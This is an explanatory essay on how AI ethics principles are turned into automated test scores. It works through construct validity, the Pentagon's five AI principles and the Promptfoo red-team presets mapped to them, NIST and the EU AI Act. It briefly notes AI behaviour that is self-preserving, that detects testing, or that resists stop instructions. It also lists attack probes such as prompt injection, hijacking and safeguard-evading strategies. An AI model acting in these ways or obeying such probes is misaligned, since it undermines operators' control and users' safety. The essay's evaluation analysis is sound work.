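# How the Meaning of AI Principles Changes When They Become Automated Tests

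## From a principle to a test score

AI principles are short statements of qualities that AI systems, or the people responsible for them, should have. Governments, companies and standards bodies publish them, usually using words such as fair, safe, transparent and responsible. An automated test suite is software that sends inputs to an AI system and scores the replies, either by a fixed rule or with the help of another AI model. Some organisations report the scores under the names of the principles, so a chatbot might receive 97% for fairness. How much that score reflects fairness depends on the decisions people made to get from the principle to the score, and readers of the score seldom see those decisions.

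Several sorts of document and procedure lie along the way, and it is easy to mix them up:

- A principle is a statement of a quality, with no method for checking it.
- A framework is an organised set of practices for acting on principles, and organisations usually adopt one by choice.
- A law creates duties that a state can enforce.
- A standard is a technical document in which a recognised body sets out how to do something or what a product must achieve. Following one is usually voluntary, although EU law presumes that a product meeting certain official standards also meets the matching legal requirements.
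- A test is a procedure that someone runs on a particular system and that yields a result.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups an organisation's work into four functions: Govern (assign responsibility and set up procedures), Map (work out a system's benefits and risks in its intended setting), Measure (assess and track those risks) and Manage (act on them). NIST is now revising the framework, and the White House told the agency in a 2025 plan to remove the document's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

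The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits some practices, requires transparency for others, and holds "high-risk" systems to requirements that continue after sale, including monitoring and reporting serious incidents, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology explains.

### The decisions along the way

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testing generative AI is the same kind of task. People first have to define a concept in terms of things they can observe, and only then build a procedure for observing them. Their running example is a test for text that demeans social groups. To connect this example to a principle, suppose a company has promised that its chatbot will "treat everyone fairly".

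Somebody has to interpret the promise of fair treatment, which could mean equally good answers for all users, an equal share of some benefit, a way to complain, or freedom from insult. If the company settles on freedom from insult, it must then choose a construct, the abstract quality that the test will measure, and define its scope. Wallach and colleagues limit their construct to text that demeans women, people over 40 or people with disabilities, and use a definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations.

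A tester still can't count anything with that definition alone, so the next decision is which observable signs to look for. Wallach and colleagues choose wording that equates a group with animals, objects or diseases, and count how often each pattern occurs. A colleague might notice that the list leaves out common slurs. People with disabilities might want to add the word "inspirational", which an engineer could easily mistake for a compliment.

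Someone then writes the items, which are the prompts the software will send. The choice of items determines whether the score covers jokes or job references, English or Hindi, and polite or hostile users. Wallach and colleagues treat this choice as a sampling question. They say the tester should define the full population of relevant outputs and explain how they drew the sample from it.

The choice of grader decides whose judgement counts as correct. Sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, paid crowdworkers and language models may all read the same sentence differently. This can affect results a good deal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring method, used to compare systems) and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension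 and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

A threshold turns the count into a pass or a fail, so it determines how much demeaning text is acceptable. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for AI ethics principles, and found that many came without guidance on setting a meaningful threshold.

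The method of combining the results determines which results can offset others. A plain sum treats one slur as equal to one animal comparison, and an average over three groups can hide a bad result for one of them. Finally, someone names the total. The calculation doesn't determine whether that name is "fairness" or "few demeaning phrases about three groups, in English", although only the second describes what the software counted.

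Teams often make several of these decisions without noticing. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to jump straight from a broad concept to a procedure. Their example is two widely used stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose creators gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation counts.

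### What a pass rate supports

Suppose the suite sends 60 independent probes and the chatbot fails none of them. If its true failure rate on such probes were 5%, the chance of 60 clean replies would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. A clean run is therefore good evidence against failure rates above roughly 5%, but weak evidence against lower ones. Solving $(1-p)^{60} = 0.05$ gives the exact limit at 95% confidence, $p \approx 4.9\%$. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would fail about 49,000 times daily. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean probes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

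The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent and that the grader catches every failure, conditions that a dashboard rarely displays. Sixty rewordings of one question support a much weaker conclusion than 60 independent probes. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the limit roughly doubles, to 9.7%.

Educational testers have a useful way to separate these conditions. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) describes three assumptions behind any use of a test score: that the scoring is sound, that similar items would produce much the same score, and that the score carries over to behaviour outside the test. The 4.9% figure applies only to the second assumption. If every probe was a short question in English, the figure puts no limit on failures in long conversations or in other languages. The third assumption has also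 become harder to support, because advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as *Issues in Science and Technology* notes.

### Construct validity

Calculating the score this way assumes that a "failure" in the test is a failure of fairness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea from psychology, education and political science into the study of computer systems. They argue that many of the harms researchers had attributed to biased software arise in the gap between a construct and its operationalization, the choice of observable things to stand for it.

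One of their cases is software that American hospitals used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the software passed over many of them.

Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar scores. They cite a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. It gave a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They then set out seven kinds of evidence for validity.

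| Kind of evidence | Question | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Income, as a measure of social standing, puts a chief executive above a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
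| Discriminant | Do the scores follow some other construct instead? | Only 18% of the patients that one health-care model selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that the measure did not use? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in actual health. |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what researchers already know? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families are an exception. |
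| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Schools taught to the test, and districts used the scores in deciding whom to employ. |

No single row establishes that a test is valid, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity comes in degrees. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half reported no validation.

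Desai and colleagues used convergent and discriminant evidence to examine BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. If BBQ accuracy measured bias, it should rank models much as other bias benchmarks do. But its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

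Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so their result does not prove that BBQ measures reasoning alone. The method does not relabel every benchmark, since one for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, matched its own label far better than any alternative they tried. The BBQ finding matters because companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

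### Choosing a measure as an act of governance

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that every measure contains assumptions, which are decisions that reflect somebody's values. An employer who measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years has decided, perhaps without meaning to, that existing pay gaps between men and women are gaps in quality. Jacobs applies the same reasoning to whether a system is fair or responsible, since whoever picks the measure decides part of what those words will require.

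One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Jacobs and Wallach, journalists found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

Both sides could be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and is right about 80% of those it flags in each, so it is fair in the maker's sense. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). When the underlying rates of reoffending differ, no imperfect tool can equalise every such measure at once. Whoever chooses which number to report as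 "fairness" is therefore choosing whose complaint counts, and can't settle that with statistics.

Every measurement involves assumptions. Even to measure a person's height, someone must decide whether shoes count, an example Jacobs and Wallach use. That decision usually matters little, but people with opposed interests want different things from "fair", so it matters who chooses the definition and whether anyone else can see the choice. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan warn that when public agencies buy AI systems, decisions officials once made openly can move into a private vendor's design work. Writing the definition down will not end the disagreement, but it gives people outside the engineering team something specific to object to.

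### Narrowing, substitution and change of subject

Narrowing happens when a test covers only part of a principle. The chatbot company promised fair treatment and tested for insults to three groups, so a chatbot that politely gave older users worse advice would pass. Some narrowing is unavoidable, since nobody can measure every meaning of fairness at once. It does little harm if the score's label describes what was tested, but it misleads if the score keeps the principle's broad name. The nearest established term is "construct underrepresentation", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the threats to validity.

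Substitution means testing a different and easier quality under the principle's name. The makers of COMPAS set out to estimate reoffending, but defined it as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are easy to count, but they include innocent people, miss crimes that the police never solve, and depend on where the police patrol. A related problem is "construct-irrelevant variance", which means differences in scores that come from something other than the quality the test is meant to measure. Adding more items of the same sort fixes neither problem, because more arrest records make the measurement of arrests more precise without making arrests a better measure of crime.

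Turning a principle into a test can change its subject, so that a duty of people or organisations becomes a property of a model's output. In its framework, NIST describes responsibility largely as belonging to organisations and professionals. Organisations answer for the effects of their decisions, and the people who build or deploy AI recognise the influence they have. An automated test might send a chatbot 200 harmful requests, count the refusals, and report "Responsibility: 94%". That figure may be accurate and useful, but the replies don't show whether anyone at the company investigates complaints or has the authority to switch the system off.

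The supply of existing measures makes this change easy to fall into. In the collection that Rismani and colleagues assembled from computing research, 57% of the measures assess the model and 43% assess its output, with some assessing both. Responsibility is one of seven principles that together account for about a tenth of the measures. A tester looking for a ready-made measure of responsibility will find few, and many more that score a model's output.

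## The Pentagon's five AI principles as a software test pack

Promptfoo, a free tool that sends automated prompts to applications built on language models, includes ready-made tests of responsibility. One of its presets groups tests under the five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted for its own AI in February 2020. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses. Most are promises about what the department and its staff will do, while Promptfoo's tests check how an AI application replies.

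### What the department promised

The adopted wording, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives in full, comes down to this:

- Responsible: staff "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
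- Traceable: the relevant staff will understand the technology and how people developed it, with the help of "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".
- Reliable: each system will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and will undergo testing for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department will build systems that do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it will be able to "disengage or deactivate" any that show unintended behaviour.

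Most of this language came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists that advises the department. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it at the time. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the department asked for the principles in 2018, after about 4,000 Google employees petitioned the company to stop work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI.

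The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which followed 15 months of study, explains the thinking behind each word. The Board based its responsibility principle on the position that AI systems are tools with no legal or moral agency, so only people can be responsible. It described three layers of responsibility, the first of which belongs to the people with authority over design, purchase, testing and training. The second belongs to commanders and operators during hostilities, who need training and information about a system's behaviour before anyone can hold them to account. The third applies after hostilities end, when the department can discipline its own people and the United States answers for wrongful acts under international law.

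The Board avoided the word "fair" because the department wants an unfair advantage in combat. It also wanted some bias, since a targeting system should target enemy combatants rather than civilians. It expected the equitable principle to matter more outside combat. One of its examples was software that uses biased historical records to select service members for promotion. The Board wanted staff to have a way to dispute such evaluations.

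The Board treated traceability largely as a matter of keeping records. It recommended datasheets, which document where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, and logs of who used a system and why. It also suggested one automated method, which was to probe a deployed system with hypothetical cases, check for bias and brittleness, and keep the results as a history of how the system behaved.

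### The off switch in three drafts

The Board voted on its text at a public meeting on 31 October 2019. Deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). The draft said it must be possible to deactivate misbehaving systems, but not who or what would deactivate them. According to Defense Daily (2019), Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the Board, wanted an explicit rule that a human could always do so. He argued that AI systems can behave in ways their designers struggle to predict, and that some of this behaviour is self-preserving, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. Schmidt proposed allowing either a human or an automatic system to deactivate them, and the amended principles passed unanimously.

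The department then changed the wording again.

| Version of "governable" | What systems should detect and avoid | Who or what deactivates them | What behaviour justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft before the vote | Unintended harm and disruption | Not specified | Unintended "escalatory or other behavior" |
| Board's recommendation, October 2019 | Unintended harm or disruption | "Human or automated" | Unintended "escalatory or other behavior" |
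| Adopted principle, February 2020 | Unintended consequences | Not specified | Unintended behaviour |

The Board had voted to change the position on who deactivates a system, but the department went back to the earlier one. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers making the language suitable for the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020).

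The deletion probably changed the meaning less than it seems to. The Board's wording, "human or automated", would already have allowed an automatic cut-off with no human button, so Hillis had lost the main point before the lawyers saw the text. The Board had also hesitated to demand a complete off switch. In a footnote, it pointed out that the military may use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. But every draft kept the ability to deactivate a system, and Shanahan described it as the meaning of the principle. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes him as saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems.

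The department changed the other principles too. The Board had made human beings responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the department dropped that word. It also changed the instruction to "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize" it. In the traceable principle, it replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel" as the people who must understand a system, which Shanahan presented as going further than the Board had asked.

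### The department's own route to testing

In 2022 the department issued a strategy with 64 lines of work for putting the principles into practice. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released the strategy's central product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, to the public in November 2023, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023).

The toolkit takes a project team through a long series of questions and offers more than 70 software tools to help answer them. The team first writes down the project's risks as short "statements of concern" and decides how to measure each one. It then tries to reduce the risks, evaluates progress, completes the documentation and monitors the system in use. According to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, each item comes with a chart showing who is responsible or accountable for it and whom the team should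 consult or inform.

The department labels some questions as gates, which a team should settle before moving to the next stage of development. It mostly lets each project choose the metrics and pass marks for those gates, because it thinks the project's own people know what is appropriate. According to the Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority. But a revised directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show that they have plans for following the principles, and a team could use the toolkit's paperwork to do that.

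The department illustrates "governable" with a project that detects and tracks objects. It suggests tools that estimate how competent the system is to judge a particular case, for instance by recognising an image unlike those in its training data. The department notes that these tools address only part of the clause on detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. It also examined each part of every principle to find where no adequate tool existed yet.

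CDAO (2024) added four frameworks for test and evaluation in May 2024. They cover the model itself, the people working with it, the larger system around it, and its performance in realistic operations. Suppose the department buys a model that labels vehicles in drone footage. A model test would count the wrong labels. A test of how people use the model might show that tired analysts accept the labels without checking them, and an integration test might show that the labels reach the analysts' screens too late. The operational test would use the model, the analysts, and the larger system together in a representative mission against a realistic adversary.

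The department has automated some of this work. It funds software libraries that cover only model testing, starting with image classification and object detection. Even for this testing, it warns testers that their first metrics will not be the right ones. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* adds that generative AI has made it even more important to evaluate the human and the AI as a unit.

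The department's approach depends heavily on staff who understand the system, documents that somebody reads, and thresholds that each project sets for itself. Two projects can therefore both claim to have met a principle after applying very different standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to move past vendor-led or ad hoc evaluation and to standardise safety thresholds when it buys AI.

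### How Promptfoo makes and grades a test

Promptfoo calls each kind of test a plugin. It has 157 plugins, each a trained model that writes hostile prompts aimed at a particular weakness, according to its *Red Team Plugins*.

Suppose a supply depot has a chatbot that is allowed to look up spare parts but not to order them. The plugin for "excessive agency" might write a batch of messages inviting the chatbot to go beyond its role, perhaps by placing an urgent order. A grader then marks each reply as a pass or a fail according to a rubric, which might count placing an order, or claiming to have placed one, as a fail.

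Users can also add attack strategies, which rework the probes to get past a system's safeguards. Some make a single attempt, while others adapt to the system's replies over a conversation. The preset's examples include strategies for "responsible", "reliable" and "governable" but not for "equitable" or "traceable", so the tests for bias and accuracy are less adversarial unless the tester runs all five lists together.

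Promptfoo's *Release Notes* describe options to add grading guidance for a plugin, set a minimum pass score, and re-grade an old scan without running it again. These options help when the standard rubric gives wrong results for an unusual application. But editing the rubric can change the pass rate for the same replies, so a reader needs the rubric as well as the score. Promptfoo lets users read the full grading prompts. Its reports also convert results into a risk score from 0 to 10, using severity, probability and impact.

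### The five lists

Promptfoo's *DoD AI Ethical Principles* assigns plugins to each principle as follows. A plugin's name is in brackets where it differs much from its description.

| Principle | Promptfoo's summary of it | What the plugins look for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Humans remain accountable for AI outcomes | Taking too much initiative (excessive agency); failing to notice that a measurable target differs from the real goal (goal misalignment); accepting a user's false assumption (overreliance); doing off-topic or unauthorised work (hijacking) |
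| Equitable | AI use should minimise unintended bias | Bias by age, disability, gender and race; hate speech |
| Traceable | Decisions and outputs should be auditable | False or misleading statements (hallucination); misinformation; made-up citations (source attribution); claims that nobody could verify |
| Reliable | Systems should be safe, secure and effective in intended contexts | Misinformation; unsafe advice; running smuggled commands on a computer (shell injection) or database (SQL injection); fetching forbidden resources (SSRF); access to debugging commands; wasting computing power on needless reasoning |
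| Governable | Operators should detect and disable unintended behaviour | Excessive agency; hijacking; obeying instructions hidden in inserted text (indirect prompt injection); dropping the developer's instructions (system prompt override); ignoring users' roles (RBAC); letting users reach forbidden functions (BFLA) or data (BOLA); revealing its tools |

The lists contain 28 entries but only 25 different plugins, because excessive agency, hijacking and misinformation each appear twice.

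In the "responsible" list, the principle changes in stages from one about people to one about software. Promptfoo's summary makes humans accountable for outcomes, which is closer to the Board's draft than to the adopted text. Its longer description is about "responsible AI systems" that keep humans in control and prevent unapproved autonomous behaviour. This makes responsibility a quality of the software, although the Board began by insisting that software can't be responsible for anything. All four plugins then test the software's replies. The overreliance plugin, for example, tests whether the software accepts what a mistaken person says, though its name suggests people trusting a machine too much.

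None of the four plugins tests whether a named person is accountable for what the system does, and no prompt could establish that. The evidence would be in records such as contracts, orders and complaint files. Promptfoo's general catalogue lists three of the four plugins under "brand", the category for behaviour that could damage a company's reputation. That category is reasonable, and it shows how far the tests are from assessing the Board's layers of command and legal liability.

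Promptfoo's web page describes "governable" systems as ones that let operators "detect, constrain, and shut down unsafe behavior", but its tests do not cover shutdown. The same page lists three aims for the tests: control boundaries and hijacking, attacks through prompts, and enforcement of permissions. None of the eight plugins orders the system to stop and checks that it does.

The list is best classed as a substitution, because it tests resistance to intruders in place of the operator's ability to intervene. A system that refused every mid-task instruction to change course would do well on hijacking and override probes, but it could be very hard to stop if the operator's only way to stop it was to send it a message. There is still a case for calling the list a narrowing, since an operator has lost control of a hijacked system, and a system that resists hijacking is more likely to "fulfill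 its intended functions", as the principle requires.

This omission is easier to repair than the one under "responsible", because software can test an off switch. A test program could start an AI agent on a long task, send the authorised stop signal, and check the logs to confirm that every action ended within, say, five seconds. It could repeat the test while the agent was waiting for another program or had handed part of the job to a second agent. A tester would need access to the system's controls and logs as well as its chat window, which may be one reason a general-purpose preset leaves this test out.

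Promptfoo advises that security and access-control tests do not apply to a foundation model, meaning a general model with no application built around it. This excludes seven of the eight "governable" plugins. The eighth, excessive agency, also appears under "responsible", so every "governable" test that applies to a foundation model is also a "responsible" test.

The overlap also makes results for full applications harder to interpret. Suppose each plugin sends ten probes, and a chatbot fails all ten hijacking probes but passes everything else. Its pass rate would be 75% for "responsible" (30 of 40) and 87.5% for "governable" (70 of 80). A reader might conclude that the chatbot has two ethical weaknesses of different sizes, when both scores reflect the same ten failures.

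Under "traceable", the department promised that its staff would understand how a system was developed, with auditable methods and records of the data and design. Promptfoo's summary replaces this with auditable "decisions and outputs", and its plugins mostly check whether the outputs are true or verifiable. This substitution shifts attention from the staff's understanding to the model's replies, so a model with no record of its training data could pass all four tests.

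The source-attribution plugin comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "traceable". It checks for fabricated references in systems that look up documents before they answer. This only helps a reader follow an answer back to a document, while the department wanted its staff to be able to examine how people had built the system. Promptfoo added this plugin in January 2026 and the one for unverifiable claims in August 2025, so the current list is about six years newer than the principle.

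The Board's idea of probing deployed systems partly supports the preset here. A team that ran these scans every week and kept the prompts, replies and grading rules would build up the sort of operating history the Board had in mind. But traceability would come from keeping those records, not from passing the scans, so a failed scan kept on file would serve it as well as a clean one.

The "equitable" list mainly narrows the principle. Four characteristics and hate speech are a sensible start for testing a chatbot, although the list leaves out religion, for which Promptfoo has a separate plugin. The list is less suited to the case that worried the Board. A promotion system might never produce an offensive sentence and still rank women lower because past promotion boards did. To find that bias, a tester would compare the system's rankings across many real or realistic personnel files. Under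 the principle, the department also commits to "deliberate steps", such as checking data sources, but the system's replies cannot confirm that anyone took them.

"Reliable" is the closest match of the five, since the principle calls for testing and names security as one of its subjects. Five of the seven plugins deal with security. But the tests again narrow the principle, which also covers effectiveness within a defined use. None of the seven measures how well a system does its job, so the depot's chatbot could resist every attack and still give the wrong part number one time in five. Promptfoo can also run accuracy tests, but a team would have to write them for its own application.

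### The case for the preset

A developer can run Promptfoo's whole preset by adding one line to a configuration file, and can run it again after every change to the software. This makes it easier for the department to keep its promise to test systems throughout their lives, which is hard to do with methods that need a panel of experts each time. CDAO's briefing lists testers' lack of AI knowledge among the main problems, and CDAO aims to give people without that expertise a solution that is 80% to 90% complete. An automated scan fits that aim well. It also gives a project specific tests to start from where the toolkit leaves the choice of metrics open.

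The tests also check for faults that matter. If a prompt gets a system to hand over another user's records, the tester has found a real security flaw, however one defines "governable". One confirmed case is enough to justify a repair. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence, because a system that passes ten independent probes could still fail up to 26% of such probes (at 95% confidence). The preset is therefore better at finding faults than at certifying that a system is ethical.

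Promptfoo describes the preset modestly, as a way to measure "ethical and security risk with repeatable tests", and suggests combining it with other frameworks. Because it published the lists, critics can see which plugin stands for which principle and dispute the choices. Most of the problem would go away if reports used narrower labels, such as "resistance to hijacking and unauthorised access" in place of "governable".

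A "repeatable" scan may still use different questions each time, because models write the probes, and users can change the grading rules between scans. A team that wants to compare this month's result with last month's should keep the questions and grading rules fixed.

### Who owns the tests, and who approved them

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents. The terms were undisclosed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The deal was still subject to closing conditions that day, but Promptfoo has since described itself as part of OpenAI. Its code remains open source. Webster and D'Angelo say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers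 had used the tool by the time of the sale.

A company that sells AI models therefore owns a tool that people use to attack and compare models, including those of its competitors. Open code reduces the risk of quiet favouritism, because outsiders can inspect changes. Some risk remains because 16 of the preset's 25 plugins in the free edition rely on models that run remotely, which users can't inspect by reading the code.

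OpenAI's announcement also uses "traceability" to describe features that help organisations document their testing and monitor changes over time. That meaning is closer to the Pentagon's than anything in the preset's "traceable" list.

Promptfoo made the mapping itself and does not claim that the department has endorsed it. Promptfoo is not among the 11 testing tools in CDAO's briefing, which includes a disclaimer that naming a company or vendor is not an endorsement. CDAO says the same about the open-source tools in its own toolkit and tells staff to follow the normal software approval process before using them.

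## The NIST framework and the EU AI Act as scan presets

Promptfoo has similar presets for NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, which are longer and more detailed than the Pentagon's principles. Those principles are a sentence or two each, so people can disagree about what they cover. The framework and the Act have numbered clauses, so readers can compare a clause with the tests named after it. In July 2026, the two presets covered the framework's Measure function and two parts of the Act: Article 5, which bans some practices, and Annex III, which lists high-risk uses.

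### NIST's Measure function

Measure has 22 subcategories, each describing something an organisation should achieve. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* restates 21 of them and assigns plugins to 20. The table compares ten of the restatements with the official wording in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Both versions are shortened.

| Subcategory | Official text | Paraphrase in the preset | Plugins |
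|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Monitor the system's functions and behaviour in production | Evaluate the system regularly for safety risks | Excessive agency; misinformation |
| 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of that finding | Show that the system is valid and reliable | Excessive agency |
| 2.6 | Evaluate safety regularly; show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that the system can fail safely | Evaluate the potential for misuse and abuse | Chemical and biological weapons; indiscriminate weapons; unsafe practices |
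| 2.8 | Examine risks associated with transparency and accountability | Evaluate privacy and data protection practices | Access to forbidden functions (BFLA) or data (BOLA); ignoring users' roles (RBAC) |
| 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context | Assess and document "risk values" | Excessive agency |
| 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | The same | Harassment and bullying; hate; insults |
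| 2.13 | Evaluate how well the organisation's own tests and metrics work | Assess how well transparency methods and tools work | Excessive agency |
| 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and build this into evaluation | Let users and stakeholders report problems | Excessive agency; misinformation |
| 4.1 | Connect measurement to the setting of use, and consult experts and users | A repeat of 3.3 | Excessive agency; misinformation |
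| 4.3 | Identify improvements or declines from consultation and field data | Connect improvements or declines to business value or sustainability | Excessive agency; misinformation |

Promptfoo's paraphrases of 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 2.9 and 2.13 each describe a different task from NIST's. Misnumbering may be part of the problem, since the preset's 2.4 resembles NIST's 2.6 and its 4.2 resembles NIST's 4.3. Misnumbering is less likely to explain 2.8, which the preset describes as being about privacy. NIST covers privacy separately in 2.10, which Promptfoo paraphrases correctly, so the preset has two subcategories on privacy and none on accountability.

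The mistake also affects the tests. The three plugins under 2.8 check whether users can reach functions and records that they shouldn't, which is useful to know. But a company that showed a customer a clean result for 2.8 would be using evidence about access permissions to answer a question about accountability. In its companion guide, *Measure*, NIST suggests using accountability metrics to find out whether designers, developers and deployers keep clear lines of responsibility and are open to inquiries.

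Under 2.6, NIST asks for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when used beyond the limits of its knowledge, and mentions response times for failures. Two of the three plugins check whether a chatbot will help someone make weapons. A chatbot that advises on boiler repairs could refuse every question about nerve agents and still give confident instructions for a boiler it has no information about. The unsafe-practices plugin might catch some of those answers, but it wouldn't show how quickly anyone noticed and stepped in.

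A preset can paraphrase a requirement correctly and still test for the wrong thing. The three fairness plugins under 2.11 look for abusive language, so a chatbot that politely suggested lower opening salaries to women than to men could pass them all. Testing for abuse in place of bias was avoidable, because Promptfoo has plugins for bias. Promptfoo's *ISO 42001* describes a preset for the international standard on AI management systems, and that preset's fairness list has plugins for bias by age, disability, gender and race, along with the hate plugin. The same chatbot could fail on fairness under that preset and pass under the NIST one.

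The 20 subcategories use only seven different sets of tests. Nine subcategories test for excessive agency and misinformation, four test for excessive agency alone, and three use the same five privacy plugins. The excessive-agency plugin therefore contributes to 13 of the 20 results, and a single fault in it can distort far more scores than a fault could in the Pentagon preset. It is also the only test of whether a system is "valid and reliable", so a chatbot that gave the wrong train times would pass as long as it didn't try to do anything else.

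The clearest mismatch is 3.3, which concerns complaints and appeals. Suppose one benefits office gives claimants no way to contest a decision, but its chatbot stays within its role and states only facts. Another office has an excellent appeals procedure, but its chatbot sometimes makes things up. The first office passes 3.3 and the second fails, although the second better fits NIST's text. The results could be accurate about both chatbots without showing how either office handles appeals.

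Promptfoo leaves out subcategory 1.3, which calls for regular assessments to involve people other than the system's front-line developers, and for the organisation to consult affected communities where necessary. A scan that developers run on their own product cannot replace either.

The White House's instruction to remove references to misinformation would barely change the framework's Measure function, because none of its 22 subcategories mentions misinformation. Promptfoo, however, maps its misinformation plugin to nine of them. NIST was still revising the framework when it last updated its pages, so these numbers may change.

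### The EU AI Act's bans and high-risk uses

NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST says its suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist". Mistakes about the EU AI Act can cost more, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, according to Promptfoo's *EU AI Act*.

The table shows Promptfoo's tests for Article 5, as the EU enacted it in 2024, and for three of the eight areas in Annex III.

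| Part of the Act | What it covers | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Hijacking; respect for the user's intentions (intent); excessive agency |
| Article 5(b) | Exploiting age, disability or hardship in ways that cause significant harm | Hijacking; impersonation (imitation); misinformation |
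| Article 5(c) | Social scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Misinformation; overreliance |
| Article 5(d), (e) and (f) | Predicting crime from profiling alone; building face databases by untargeted scraping; inferring emotions at work or in education | None |
| Article 5(g) | Using biometric data to infer race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits | Disclosing personal data on request; leaking it between sessions; other privacy violations |
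| Article 5(h) | Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions | The same three |
| Annex III: critical infrastructure | Safety components for traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure | Smuggled commands (shell and SQL injection); fetching forbidden resources (SSRF); excessive agency |
| Annex III: employment | Recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers | Impersonation; disclosing personal data on request; overreliance |
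| Annex III: essential services | Decisions on public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency response | Disclosing personal data on request; leaking it between sessions; excessive agency |

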